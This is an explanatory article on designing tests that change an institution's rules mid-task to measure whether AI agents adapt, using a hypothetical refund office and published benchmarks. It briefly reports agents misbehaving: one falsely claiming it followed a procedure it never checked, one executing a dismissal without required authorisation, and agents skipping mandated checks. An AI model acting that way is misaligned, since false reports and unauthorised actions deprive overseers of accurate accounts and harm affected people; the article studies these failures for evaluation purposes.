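# Changing the rules during a test: how to measure whether AI agents adapt in simulated institutions

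## What a rule-change test is and why static tests can mislead

A rule-change test measures whether an AI agent notices and adjusts when the rules that determine the right action change partway through its work. An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. At each step it might look up a record, send a message or issue a payment, then read the result and choose what to do next. Most evaluations of agents keep the same rules from start to finish, but a rule-change test might alter a shop's returns policy or the procedure for approving a loan while the agent is working. Psychologists have long tested people similarly, with card-sorting tasks whose sorting rule changes without warning.

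### Environments, institutions and rules

Such a test takes place in an *agent environment*, a simulated setting in which an agent observes, acts through tools and receives a score for the result. In a well-known example, *τ-bench* (2024), the agent handles customer service for a simulated shop or airline. It has a written policy, talks to a customer played by a second language model, and can access the database of orders only through a set of tools. *τ-bench* designs each customer's instructions so that the policy permits exactly one outcome. When the conversation ends, a program computes the score from the final state of the database and the agent's messages to the customer. In engineering guidance from January 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a single problem of this kind, with defined inputs and success criteria, a *task*, and one attempt at it a *trial*. A model's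 output varies from run to run, so a single trial is weak evidence.

The parts of a test environment hold different information. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated businesses, the agent gets the policy text, the tool definitions, and whatever the customer and the tools send back. The simulated customer holds private facts about the case. The outcome checker uses the customer's goal, some reference facts, and the final state of the business records. A rule-change test depends on this separation because, after a change, the checker has to apply a rule that the agent may not have found yet.

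A *simulated institution* is an agent environment with roles, written rules, records and consequences. It can be as small as a refund office or as large as a legislature. *AutoBuddy* (2026) shows how detailed these environments have become. A language model expands a short specification into a company profile. The generator then creates staff with dated employment histories, assigns access rights based on those histories, and fills the mail, chat, calendars and shared files. The agent works from one employee's workspace on tasks for which the generator has recorded the right outcomes.

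In a *static test*, the rules, tools and scoring stay the same throughout. In *τ-bench*, for example, the same policy applies from the customer's first message to the last. A *rule change* is any change to the policy, procedure, tool or pay-off that decides which action is right. A new layout for the refund form changes the environment and may well cause an agent to make mistakes, but it is not a rule change because the office still owes the customer the same amount. A *rule version* is one complete set of rules, together with the date or step from which it applies.

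### Fitting the conditions and knowing the answers

An agent can do well on a static test by relying on features of its environment that no longer hold once the environment changes. This is *overfitting to fixed conditions*, and it is easy to confuse with the more familiar fault of having seen the test's answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that second fault. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, a popular set of 500 software-repair tasks, after finding that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task text for some of the tasks. OpenAI compares this to showing students the exam and its solutions in advance. New questions fix this fault without any change to the test's rules.

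Fresh questions do not prevent overfitting to fixed conditions. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, showed this overfitting in a setting where leaked answers could not explain it. They trained a small language model (seven billion parameters) to answer questions about places in Beijing with twelve lookup tools. They replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings, and drew the training and test questions from separate parts of the database. One tool's description gave the discounted adult ticket price as 0.5 times the original. For the test, they changed this factor to 0.1 and left the tool's interface alone, so an agent that read the description had all the information it needed. A version of the model trained to imitate worked examples fell from 82% of answers correct with the old factor to 69% with the new one. A version trained by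 reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct final answers, stayed at about 92%.

The trend during imitation training is more informative than the final result. Between step 200 and step 800, accuracy with the old factor rose from about 66% to 82%, while accuracy with the new factor fell from 73% to 69%. Anyone who watched only the static score would have seen steady improvement. The drop on price questions alone was probably larger, because they make up only about a third of the dataset and the other questions do not depend on the discount.

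Reinforcement learning did not protect against every rule change. When Lv and colleagues reversed the order in which the tools depended on one another, and documented the new order, both versions fell to about 48% of their former accuracy. These results all come from one small model, and the rules changed between training and test rather than during a task. They show that a static score can rise while the fault goes undetected, but they don't show how common the fault is in larger models.

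D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of reliance on fixed conditions in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a frontier model's successful runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and wrote a script of about one megabyte that replays them without checking the screen. The script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On a similar benchmark for phones, the script scored 41.5% and the model 32.7%.

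If a task always starts from the same state, a recording that worked once will work again, so the script succeeds if at least one of the *k* recorded attempts did. For a model that solves the task with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 83% when *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5. On DigiWorld, the team's own benchmark, the data, visual theme and starting screen vary from run to run. The script's score fell to 6.9% there, while the model scored 45.7%.

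Varying the starting conditions is enough to catch a script that replays fixed actions, and it takes less work than changing the rules. It would not catch an agent that always applies one fixed rule, because such an agent may read any screen and handle any customer correctly until that rule changes.

### A refund office with one change of rule

A hypothetical refund office handles 100 requests, one after another. For the first 40, the office owes a refund if the customer asks within 30 days of purchase. From request 41, the limit is 14 days. Both before and after the change, 50% of requests come within 14 days of purchase, 30% come at 15 to 30 days, and 20% come later.

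| Time since purchase | Requests 1–40 (30-day limit) | Requests 41–100 (14-day limit) | Errors if the agent keeps the 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 days | 20, refund | 30, refund | 0 |
| 15 to 30 days | 12, refund | 18, refuse | 18 |
| Over 30 days | 8, refuse | 12, refuse | 0 |

A customer who asks after five days gets a refund under either limit, and a customer who asks after 45 days gets none under either. A customer who asks after 20 days gets a refund under the old limit but not under the new one. A request like this is a *diagnostic case* because the old and new rules lead to different decisions, so the agent's answer shows which rule it follows. In this office, only requests made between the two limits are diagnostic.

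An agent that never adopts the 14-day limit makes no mistakes in the first 40 requests. Of the remaining 60, it decides 42 correctly, because both limits lead to the same decision, and pays 18 refunds that the office does not owe. It scores 0 out of 18 on the cases that could show adaptation, but its total of 82 out of 100 makes it look like a competent agent that made a few mistakes.

An agent that switched rules at request 41 but made 18 careless errors elsewhere would also score 82%. The score also depends on how many requests fall between 15 and 30 days. If only 5% did, the agent that never adapts would make 3 errors and score 97%. In a static version of the office, with the 30-day limit throughout, the same agent would score 100%.

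### The case for changing rules at runtime

Institutions change their rules, and agents working in them have kept following the old ones. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a group of agents that ran identity checks on applicants for a consumer credit product, using a policy retrieved from a document store. The compliance team removed an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. An automatic feed delivered the new policy, but a person still had to approve it. In the meantime, the system kept retrieving the withdrawn policy and requiring the extra step from applicants who no longer needed it. Internal audit found the problem, which neither the agents nor the operational monitoring had caught.

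The account is not entirely consistent. Guda and colleagues describe the sign-off as the cause of the delay in one passage and as the remedy that followed the failure in another. Either way, the fault lay in the document store that supplied the model, and the model applied the policy it received. A model tested on its own, with the current policy pasted into its instructions, could have passed and still failed in this deployment, so a test of such a system has to include the store. It also has to include applicants above the credit-score threshold, because those below it needed the extra step under both versions of the policy and could not reveal the fault.

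It is harder to establish how much a static score overstates an agent's readiness. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, argue that evaluations with stable, specified rules often overstate readiness. They tested five models in a grid game with hidden rules, unreliable sensors and conditions that shifted every 25 steps. No model finished more than half of its episodes, even on the smallest grid, and the leading model varied with grid size. This is weak evidence about rule changes in particular, because the main experiment applied all the disturbances together. The samples were also small enough that Gemini 3 Pro's lead on the smallest grid (50%, against 48% for two rivals) was one episode out of 50.

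*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in the same setting with and without an unannounced rule change to isolate the effect of that change. In each episode, the agent handles a series of cases in a field such as healthcare or finance and picks one of four actions for each. A hidden rule links the facts of the case to the best action. Partway through the episode, a new factor replaces one of the factors in the rule, and another factor reverses its effect. Scores were 6.2 points higher on average without the change, on a scale where random choices earn 0 and the best possible choices earn 100.

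The average hides a change in ranking between two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 68 when the rule stayed fixed, 14.7 points higher than when it changed, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored close to 62 in both cases. DeepSeek's model therefore led under the fixed rule but fell to 53, nine points behind GPT-6 Sol, when the rule changed. A buyer who saw only the static scores would choose the wrong one of the two for a workplace whose rules change. The weakest models gained less than a point from a fixed rule because they had barely learned the first rule.

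Two static tests of the refund office, one with each limit, would be cheap to run and perfectly repeatable, but an agent that reads the policy once and then works from memory would pass both. It would fail only if the limit changed after it had read the policy. Aryan, Liu and Childress (2025) make this argument about reinforcement learning in *AbideGym*, where they note that most benchmarks vary conditions between episodes but not within them. In their puzzle, the key that opens a door can stop working mid-episode, and the agent has to find another way through. If an agent keeps no memory and looks up the current policy for every request, though, the two static tests would give a builder nearly all the information that a mid-run change would.

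### The case for leaving the rules alone

The first objection to changing the rules during a test is that fixed tests are easier to repeat and compare. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents at scale, credits static benchmarks with both advantages but criticizes them for measuring capability only under fixed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses *τ-bench* for related reasons. The benchmark compares the final database with a target state, so scoring doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, and its explicit rules on refunds and fees make it possible to measure whether an agent follows them.

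A careless rule change removes these advantages. If the 14-day limit takes effect at request 41 for one agent and at request 55 for another, the first faces 18 diagnostic cases and the second about 14, so their totals aren't comparable. On a live service, the testers don't control the change at all, and D'Oro and colleagues list the drift of live services among the reasons results in their field are hard to reproduce. The right answer may also become less certain. A customer who bought under the 30-day limit but makes a request under the 14-day one has at least an arguable claim, so the invented office also needs a rule for such cases.

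Fixed tests have this problem too. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*, because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. A designer who writes two versions of the rules has twice as many policies to check for loopholes.

The objection is sound against uncontrolled changes. How strongly it applies to planned changes depends on whether a designer can make them as repeatable as the rest of the test, with comparable cases, a justified answer for each, and a matched run in which the rule stays the same. The design steps that follow, from deciding what the test should show to keeping agents from learning the changes in advance, are attempts to answer the objection.

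## Choosing what the test should show: generalisation, continual learning or adaptation during a task

A good result on a rule-change test can support three claims about an agent. *Generalisation* means performing well in settings the agent did not meet in training, such as an office with an unfamiliar refund policy. *Adaptation during a task* means switching from one rule to another while the work goes on. *Continual learning* means learning from a changing stream of tasks while keeping earlier abilities that are still needed. An agent can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, so a designer has to decide which claim to test before choosing the rule changes.

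| Claim | Design in the refund office | Comparison that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Many offices, each with its own fixed rules, some of them held out of training | Scores under training rules and under held-out rules |
| Adaptation during a task | One office, where the limit falls from 30 to 14 days once the agent is reliably applying 30 | Diagnostic cases before and after the change |
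| Continual learning | One office, where the limit goes from 30 days to 14, then to 60, then back to 30 | Speed of learning each new limit, and the second 30-day period against the first |

An agent can generalise well without adapting if it reads any policy correctly on its first morning but never looks at it again. Another agent might adapt well, picking up each new limit within a few requests, but retain nothing, so that it has to work out the 30-day limit afresh when that limit returns.

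### Generalisation and the number of training conditions

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured how many training conditions an agent needs in order to generalise. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The team built a simple platform game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically endless. The team trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million steps. They then tested every agent on new levels from the same generator, and repeated the experiment five times.

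| Training levels | Small network: training levels solved | Small network: new levels solved | Larger network: training levels solved | Larger network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

For the small network, training and test scores moved in opposite directions, so choosing an agent by its training score would have selected the one trained on 100 levels, which did worst on new levels. The number of levels needed also depended on the network and the game. With 4,000 levels, the larger network was close to its ceiling and the small one was not. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes.

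Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to 16 games, called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. The team also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, where finishing a level led to the next and a failure ended the episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but shuffling the levels showed that they had learned almost nothing general. An agent trained against one fixed schedule of rule changes could learn the schedule in the same way, which is one reason to keep whole kinds of change, as well as individual rules, out of training.

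These level counts do not carry over to an office test. The agents were small networks that learned from pixels with no prior knowledge, whereas a language model can already read a refund policy it has never seen. An office test can still use the same method of generating rule sets by program, holding some out, and plotting the held-out score against the number of rule sets used in training. CoinRun's levels differ in layout, but the coin is always at the far end, so adding more levels cannot show what an agent does when the goal or the rules change.

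Work on modified Atari games comes closer to that question. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained on the original games on altered versions that were mostly easier, with no further training. In the road-crossing game *Freeway*, for example, all the cars stand still. In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use the paddle to judge the ball's position. The altered version removes that cue by freezing the opponent after it returns the ball.

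The design's strength is its use of easier versions. Added difficulty can't explain a drop in performance on an easier game, so an agent that does worse was probably relying on something other than the skill the game requires. To confirm that the versions were easier, the team had about 130 people practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then play it and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

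The comparison somewhat favours people, who always played the altered version last, after the most practice, and could learn as they played, while the agents' weights were frozen. The result is therefore strong evidence that the agents generalise poorly, but we can infer little from it about how fast they would have recovered if training had continued. *HackAtari*, the 2024 paper that introduced the modifications, reports that agents can train successfully on the altered games.

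In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote the games so that researchers can edit the rules directly, and found the same pattern. Agents trained on 15 original games performed worse under most modifications, even simplifications. The team also warns that some modifications are not meaningful tests of generalisation because they change the objective or the best strategy. For instance, their software can turn a bonus into a penalty. An agent whose weights are frozen and who is not told of the change cannot know that it should now avoid the object, so its failure is not evidence that it relied on a shortcut. Reversing a reward is a fair test only if the agent can find out about the change, from a notice or from the consequences of its actions, and has time to respond.

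### Adaptation and the need for a settled rule

A test of adaptation during a task has to change a rule that the agent was following. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, studied such changes in small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, a door opens only with a yellow key at first, and later only with a blue one. Nothing on the grid reveals the switch, so the agent has to discover it by trial and error. Balloch ran 11 learning algorithms on this puzzle and made the switch after 5 million steps. Performance often fell sharply and then climbed as the agents learned the new rule.

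Balloch measured the speed of adaptation only in runs where the agent mastered the puzzle both before and after the switch. Requiring mastery before the switch is sound, because an agent that never learned to use the yellow key has nothing to unlearn. Requiring it afterwards excludes the worst failures to adapt, so the average speed needs to appear alongside the share of agents that never recovered, which Balloch reports separately.

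Suppose a cautious agent in the refund office refuses every request made more than 14 days after purchase, whatever the policy says. It gets 12 of the first 40 requests wrong, then all 60 later requests right once the limit falls to 14 days. A tester who didn't check how it did under the first rule would conclude that it had adapted perfectly, though its behaviour never changed.

The 12 early requests that fall between 15 and 30 days can serve as the check. A designer might require the agent to pay at least 11 of them before its run counts as evidence about adaptation. An agent that flipped a coin for each request would pass about 0.3% of the time. The designer should still report how many runs failed, since a model that rarely learns the first rule, like the weakest ones on *AdaExploreBench*, is a poor choice for other reasons.

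Some changes cause no drop in score, even in an agent that has settled. In another of Balloch's puzzles, lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to cross, which opens a shorter path to the goal. Some algorithms found the shortcut. Others never did, but they scored the same as before because the long way round still worked. To detect this kind of failure, a designer has to compare the agent's score with the best result available under the new rule, rather than with the agent's earlier score.

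### Continual learning and the return of old rules

A test with a single rule change cannot show whether an agent keeps what it learned before. *TSRL* (2026) defines *catastrophic forgetting* as the loss of performance on tasks an agent had mastered when it learns new ones. Researchers usually measure it by retesting the agent on the earlier tasks. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) trained models on three tasks in turn, for 200 steps each, and scored them on all three again at step 600. It also repeated the comparison with the tasks in a second order, which matters because models have had the least time to forget the last task in a sequence.

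Forgetting is different from *loss of the ability to learn*, in which a network becomes slower to learn anything new after many rounds of training. An agent could remember every old refund limit yet take longer to learn each new one. To detect this, a tester can give the latest rule to both the experienced agent and a fresh copy, and count how many cases each needs to learn it. The experienced agent may also be slower because its old rules are interfering, so the comparison is clearest when the new rule is unrelated to the earlier ones.

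*Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on performance in another, and it can be positive or negative. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures it by running each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once without. In one of the benchmark's six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have deliberately obscure names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

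The team divides the improvement from experience by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a refund agent scored 70% with its history and 60% without, and the maximum was 100%, its normalised gain would be 10/40, or 25%. That is close to the benchmark's best result, the 25.4% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved across the six domains with its full history in view. The team observed that systems often kept early, mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Right after a rule change the gain can be negative, because an agent with no history has no outdated rule to follow. An average over the whole run would hide this, so a rule-change test should report the gain separately for each rule version.

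A similar comparison applies when the 30-day limit returns. Suppose the agent has to infer the limit from the outcomes of its decisions, and needed six diagnostic cases to get it right the first time. It has retained something useful if it needs only two the second time, but not if it needs six again. This comparison does not measure retention if the agent can see the current policy throughout, because then it has nothing to remember.

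In a working institution, many old rules never expire. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for maintaining an agent that audits mortgage documents at the Canadian bank BMO. A language model proposes edits to the agent's written procedures as policies change and reviewers report errors. Before accepting an edit, the system reruns the agent on current cases and on a sample of cases that earlier edits had fixed. It also checks each category of case separately, because a gain in overall accuracy can hide a loss in one category.

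The system compares every edit with the procedures in force at the start of the maintenance run, because small losses can compound. If each edit may lose up to 5% of the accuracy in a category relative to the edit before it, ten edits in a row could reduce that accuracy to 0.95^10, or about 60% of its starting level. Abilities that should survive can decline in the same way during a test with many rule changes, and comparing them with a fixed baseline will reveal the decline. But the old cases need new answers whenever a change affects them. If a request from the 30-day period stays in the pool with "refund" as its right answer, the test will count correct adaptation as forgetting.

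### EvoArena and its chains of versions

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) presents one of the largest benchmarks of changing environments, built by converting fixed tasks into chains of versions. Its three parts cover command-line work, software development and users' personal preferences.

The command-line part starts from 89 tasks in an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench. For each task, the team lists the objective, files, software dependencies, interfaces and checks. They then plan a series of realistic changes that keep the objective the same, and build each version on the previous one. They also confirm that a reference solution passes the tests for every version. In one series, the agent always has to publish a web page on a given port, but the deployment method, folder, permissions and policy on code branches change between versions. This produced 352 new versions, for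 a total of 441 tasks including the originals.

The software part tests agents on 50 chains of successive updates to 12 real code repositories. After each step, the testers replace the agent's update with the reference update, so that a failure at one step does not affect the next. A rule-change test can do the same. If the agent pays a refund it should have refused, the tester can correct the ledger before the next request. This makes the later cases comparable but hides how errors build up in real use.

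The preference part asks 505 multiple-choice questions about ten long conversations. A user might enjoy strenuous hikes, give them up after an injury, and later take up gentle walks. The agent has to identify the user's current preference, and some of the wrong options describe preferences the user once held.

Across eight models, average accuracy was 43.6% on the command-line tasks, 27.9% on software and 47.3% on preferences, which gives the headline figure of 39.6%. These scores measure performance in changing environments. Many of the command-line tasks are hard in their original form, so a reader would need the scores on the unmodified tasks to see how much the changes lowered accuracy. Models completed a whole chain without a mistake even less often, as one would expect when every version has to succeed.

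Xu and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to agents' memory. Most memory systems keep only the latest state, so a new rule overwrites the old one even if the old one still applies to another customer or may return. Their remedy, EvoMem, adds a history of changes to the existing memory. Each entry records the memory before and after an update, along with the reason and evidence for the change. To answer a question, the agent retrieves the relevant changes together with its current memory.

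EvoMem raised average accuracy by a small 1.5 points (2.4 on the command-line tasks, 0.4 on software and 1.7 on preferences). Two of the eight models did worse with it on software and one on preferences. The standard error of a single model's score on 441 tasks is about 2.4 points, so any one model's result could easily be chance, although all eight improved on the command-line tasks. The gain was larger, 8.3 points, on command-line tasks where the agent's reasoning or commands reused terms from a retrieved change, compared with 2.6 points on the others. But agents without EvoMem already solved 81% of the tasks in the first group and 47% of the others, so the groups differ in more than memory use.

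The command-line part of EvoArena has two limits as a guide to designing a rule-change test. First, each version is a separate episode with its own instructions and a fixed workspace, and nothing changes while the agent is working. Second, an agent with no memory of earlier versions could solve every task from the instructions alone. The chains can therefore show whether an agent copes with successive versions of a job, and whether memory of earlier ones helps or hurts, but not whether it notices a change partway through an episode.

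The new versions are also limited in the kinds of change they make. Only 4.6% of them, about 16 tasks, alter the meaning of the task, a policy or the rules of evaluation. Almost half change the format or destination of inputs and outputs. A new output folder changes which action is right, so it counts as a change of procedure, but the person who set the task still wants the same thing done. A high score on these tasks would be weak evidence that an agent can handle a new rule about who is owed a refund.

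### Adapting through context, memory or weights

*Test-time adaptation* is when an agent adjusts to a setting while in use. The agent can keep its past attempts in its context, the text the model reads before it acts. It can write notes to an external memory and retrieve them later. If its developers allow it, it can also update its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. A tester needs to know which of these methods the agent can use, because they work at different speeds and fail in different ways.

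*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct comparison of context and weights. The team gave one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, a stream of related tasks in each of four environments: a code repository, a set of everyday consumer apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. The four streams contained 109 tasks in total, and the team ran each stream in five orders. The model made 16 attempts at each new task before it could learn from it, and only those attempts counted towards its score.

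Two methods updated the model's weights. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above their group's average. SDPO trains the model to match the predictions it makes when its input also includes feedback or a successful attempt.

| What carried over from earlier tasks | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight updates by SDPO | 27.1% |
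| Weight updates by GRPO | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context (best policy) | 49.4% |
| Past attempts in context, with GRPO | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from context. Adding GRPO to the best context policy brought 2.2 points more, a small gain given standard errors of about one point on each figure. GRPO may matter more over longer streams. On the financial database, which had twice as many tasks as any other environment, GRPO alone slightly outperformed every context policy.

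The agents improved in a way that could hurt them when rules change. When given past attempts, the model looked up documentation less often and finished sooner. It also skipped checks that the current task required, and in the database environment it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking. Not looking things up was mostly harmless in these four environments because their rules never changed. In an office that had just changed its refund limit, an agent with the same habit would keep applying the old limit.

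The best way to manage context might also differ if the rules changed. The winning policy in the study kept successful attempts until the space was full and then admitted no more. If the space filled up before the change, the agent would carry only examples of the old rule. Another policy, which discards the oldest attempts to make room, scored slightly lower, at 47.9%. After a rule change, it would gradually replace the outdated examples with current ones, but it would also lose the 30-day examples before that limit returned. A test sequence that returns to the old rule could show which policy is better for an office whose rules go back and forth.

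External memory avoids the limit on space, but it has not clearly improved performance. In the experiments by Asawa and colleagues, agents did better with the full history in context than with dedicated memory systems. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the normalised gain was 25.4% with the full history and 18.2% with a notepad that the agent maintained itself. External memory can also return a rule that no longer applies, as the document store did in the case of the withdrawn identity check.

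Weight updates may be better suited to some kinds of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods on new domains, on facts that had changed since training and on experience that builds up across episodes. Methods that rewrite the prompt fitted each new stage quickly but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed facts, but noisy rewards easily disrupted it. No method was best for every pattern of change, which fits the paper's conclusion that continual learning is not a single capability. *TSRL* adds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on worked examples.

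Speed probably determines how an agent can adapt to a rule change in the middle of a task. In the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, GRPO, which updates a model's weights, learned from groups of 16 scored attempts at the same task. A refund agent decides each request once, may find out only later or never that it was wrong, and has 18 diagnostic cases after the change from which to learn the new limit. An agent can use a correction in its context on the very next request, so most rule-change tests within a single run will in practice measure adaptation through context or memory.

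A tester must also decide whether the agent may explore before the scored work begins. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, let agents explore an unfamiliar environment first and added what they learned about its behaviour to the context. Success on a set of web tasks spanning several sites rose from 2% to 23%. In a rule-change test, what the agent learned this way would date from before the change. An agent that explored thoroughly on the first day could be more confident in the old rule than one that had not explored, unless it went back and checked.

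## Building the institution and choosing which rules to change

A drop in performance is evidence about a rule change only if nothing else changed. The designer therefore needs a simulated institution whose rules are easy to replace without changing anything else. It has five parts: a record of cases, a set of tools, a written policy that the agent reads, an executable version of that policy that decides outcomes, and a log.

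### The parts of the institution

The record holds the customers, orders, dates and past refunds. From the first request, it has to contain every fact that any later rule version will use. If a later version bars refunds on opened goods, each order needs an "opened" field from the start, because adding the field at request 41 would reveal that the rules had changed. Each run should also begin with a fresh copy of the record. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) resets the customer database before every attempt at its 555 business tasks, so that one run's transactions cannot affect the next.

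The tools let the agent look up orders, read the policy, pay or refuse refunds, and pass a case to a supervisor. They should not enforce the rules unless the designer wants the agent to get that feedback. If the payment tool rejected a refund at 20 days as soon as the limit fell to 14, the agent could not make the error that the test should detect, and the rejection would reveal the new limit. The tool should instead carry out the forbidden payment and leave the checker to judge it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a set of simulated business workflows, also distinguishes between operations that an agent can technically call and those that the policy allows.

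The written policy can be a single paragraph or a large set of documents. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gives agents expert-written handbooks of 20 to 124 pages in simulated companies with email, chat and calendars. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the workflows of a payments company with 789 documents, which include both current and superseded rules, each with a stated scope and period of effect. A designer cannot simply delete the old documents, because an old rule may still apply to a past event. For example, an expired insurance policy may still cover a past incident, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

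The executable version is a program that takes a case and returns the right action. For the first 40 requests, it needs only one line: pay if the customer asks within 30 days of purchase, and otherwise refuse. The program must match the written policy, or the test will reward the wrong behaviour. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports a scheduling task whose instructions allowed at most one hour between requests, while its checker allowed 24.

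The log records every tool call with its arguments, result and time, along with the rule version in force. An agent's replies are a poor substitute for the log. Grading replies alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined closely. In one run, the agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice, and the mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

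The final state of the record can hide errors too. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, an account must keep a minimum reserve throughout. In four runs, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached its goals and ended with the balance above the minimum, but the balance had fallen below it along the way. In the refund office, an agent that pays a refund under the old limit and later reverses it leaves the same balance as an agent that refused to pay.

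Logs also help explain failures. In a medical billing task by Panavas and colleagues, the handbook required a hold on any request whose laboratory result was more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request with a result one day past that limit. The agent reported that it had followed the procedure strictly, but the log showed no attempt to open the laboratory file. After a rule change, a log can likewise show whether an agent never reopened the policy or read the 14-day limit and still applied the old one.

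### Keeping the rules in separate, numbered files

The executable rules should be in separate files from the code that runs the institution. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates lawsuits this way to study how AI litigants might exploit legal procedure. Each side chooses among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. The procedural rules are in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Each rule pairs a condition with its effects, which can include costs and temporary blocks on certain moves. In the tax file, for example, one rule starts a 20-step stay that blocks three moves, including requests for documents. Another adds three steps to the stay when a party cites certain legal provisions.

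The simulation switches from bankruptcy to patent, tax, immigration or corporate procedure by loading a different file, with no change to the code. A designer could make a new rule version by changing the 20 to a 10 or adding a fourth move to the blocked list.

Badhe's experiments compared strategies for winning and for burdening the opponent, mostly under the default bankruptcy rules, and did not use the files to measure adaptation. The language-model litigant's prompt contains its role, 13 numbers describing the state of the case, and some sample moves, but no rule text. A rule-change test built on *LegalSim* would have to add a written policy for the agent to read.

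Numbering the files lets the designer make two runs identical except for the version they load at request 41, as a no-change control requires. The designer can also bring back the 30-day limit later in the run without rewriting anything. If the log stores the version number with each decision, anyone who doubts a score can reload that version and check the case again. Before any agent sees the record, the designer can run two versions over all of it and list every case where their results differ. The agent must not have access to the files, because they contain the answers.

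### Five kinds of rule change

Rule changes differ in what they demand of an agent, and a good result on one kind is weak evidence about the others.

| Kind of change | Example in the refund office | Ability it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New number | The limit falls from 30 days to 14 | Replacing a remembered value within a familiar procedure |
| New scope | The limit falls to 14 days for electronics only | Applying a new rule to the cases it covers and to no others |
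| New structure | The office refunds unopened goods at any time and opened goods never | Using a fact that did not matter before and ignoring one that did |
| New tool or field name | The tool "issue_refund" becomes "create_credit" | Reading the current tool definitions and recovering from a failed call |
| New authority to decide | Refunds above $200 now need a supervisor's approval | Recognising that a decision now belongs to someone else |

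A new number in a rule is the easiest change to build and score, but an agent can appear to adapt to it by becoming stricter on every request. Changing which cases the rule covers can reveal this. If the new limit applies only to electronics, and six of the 18 later requests at 15 to 30 days concern electronics, those six show whether the agent has adopted the limit and the other 12 show whether it has applied it too widely.

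Changing a rule's structure makes part of the agent's routine useless. An agent that learned to check the purchase date first now has to check the condition of the goods. The hidden rule in *AdaExploreBench* changes in this way when one factor replaces another. Such changes are also harder to write clearly, so an ambiguous policy may be the cause of an agent's failure.

The test should include changes of authority because agents handle questions of authority badly even when the rules are fixed. In the study by Panavas and colleagues, one handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who was not one of them ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the full dismissal in every trial the team examined. In one trial, it searched for the written authorisation, found none, and went ahead. To test authority, the refund office's program needs a third possible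 answer, "pass to the supervisor", and the checker has to confirm from the log that approval came before payment.

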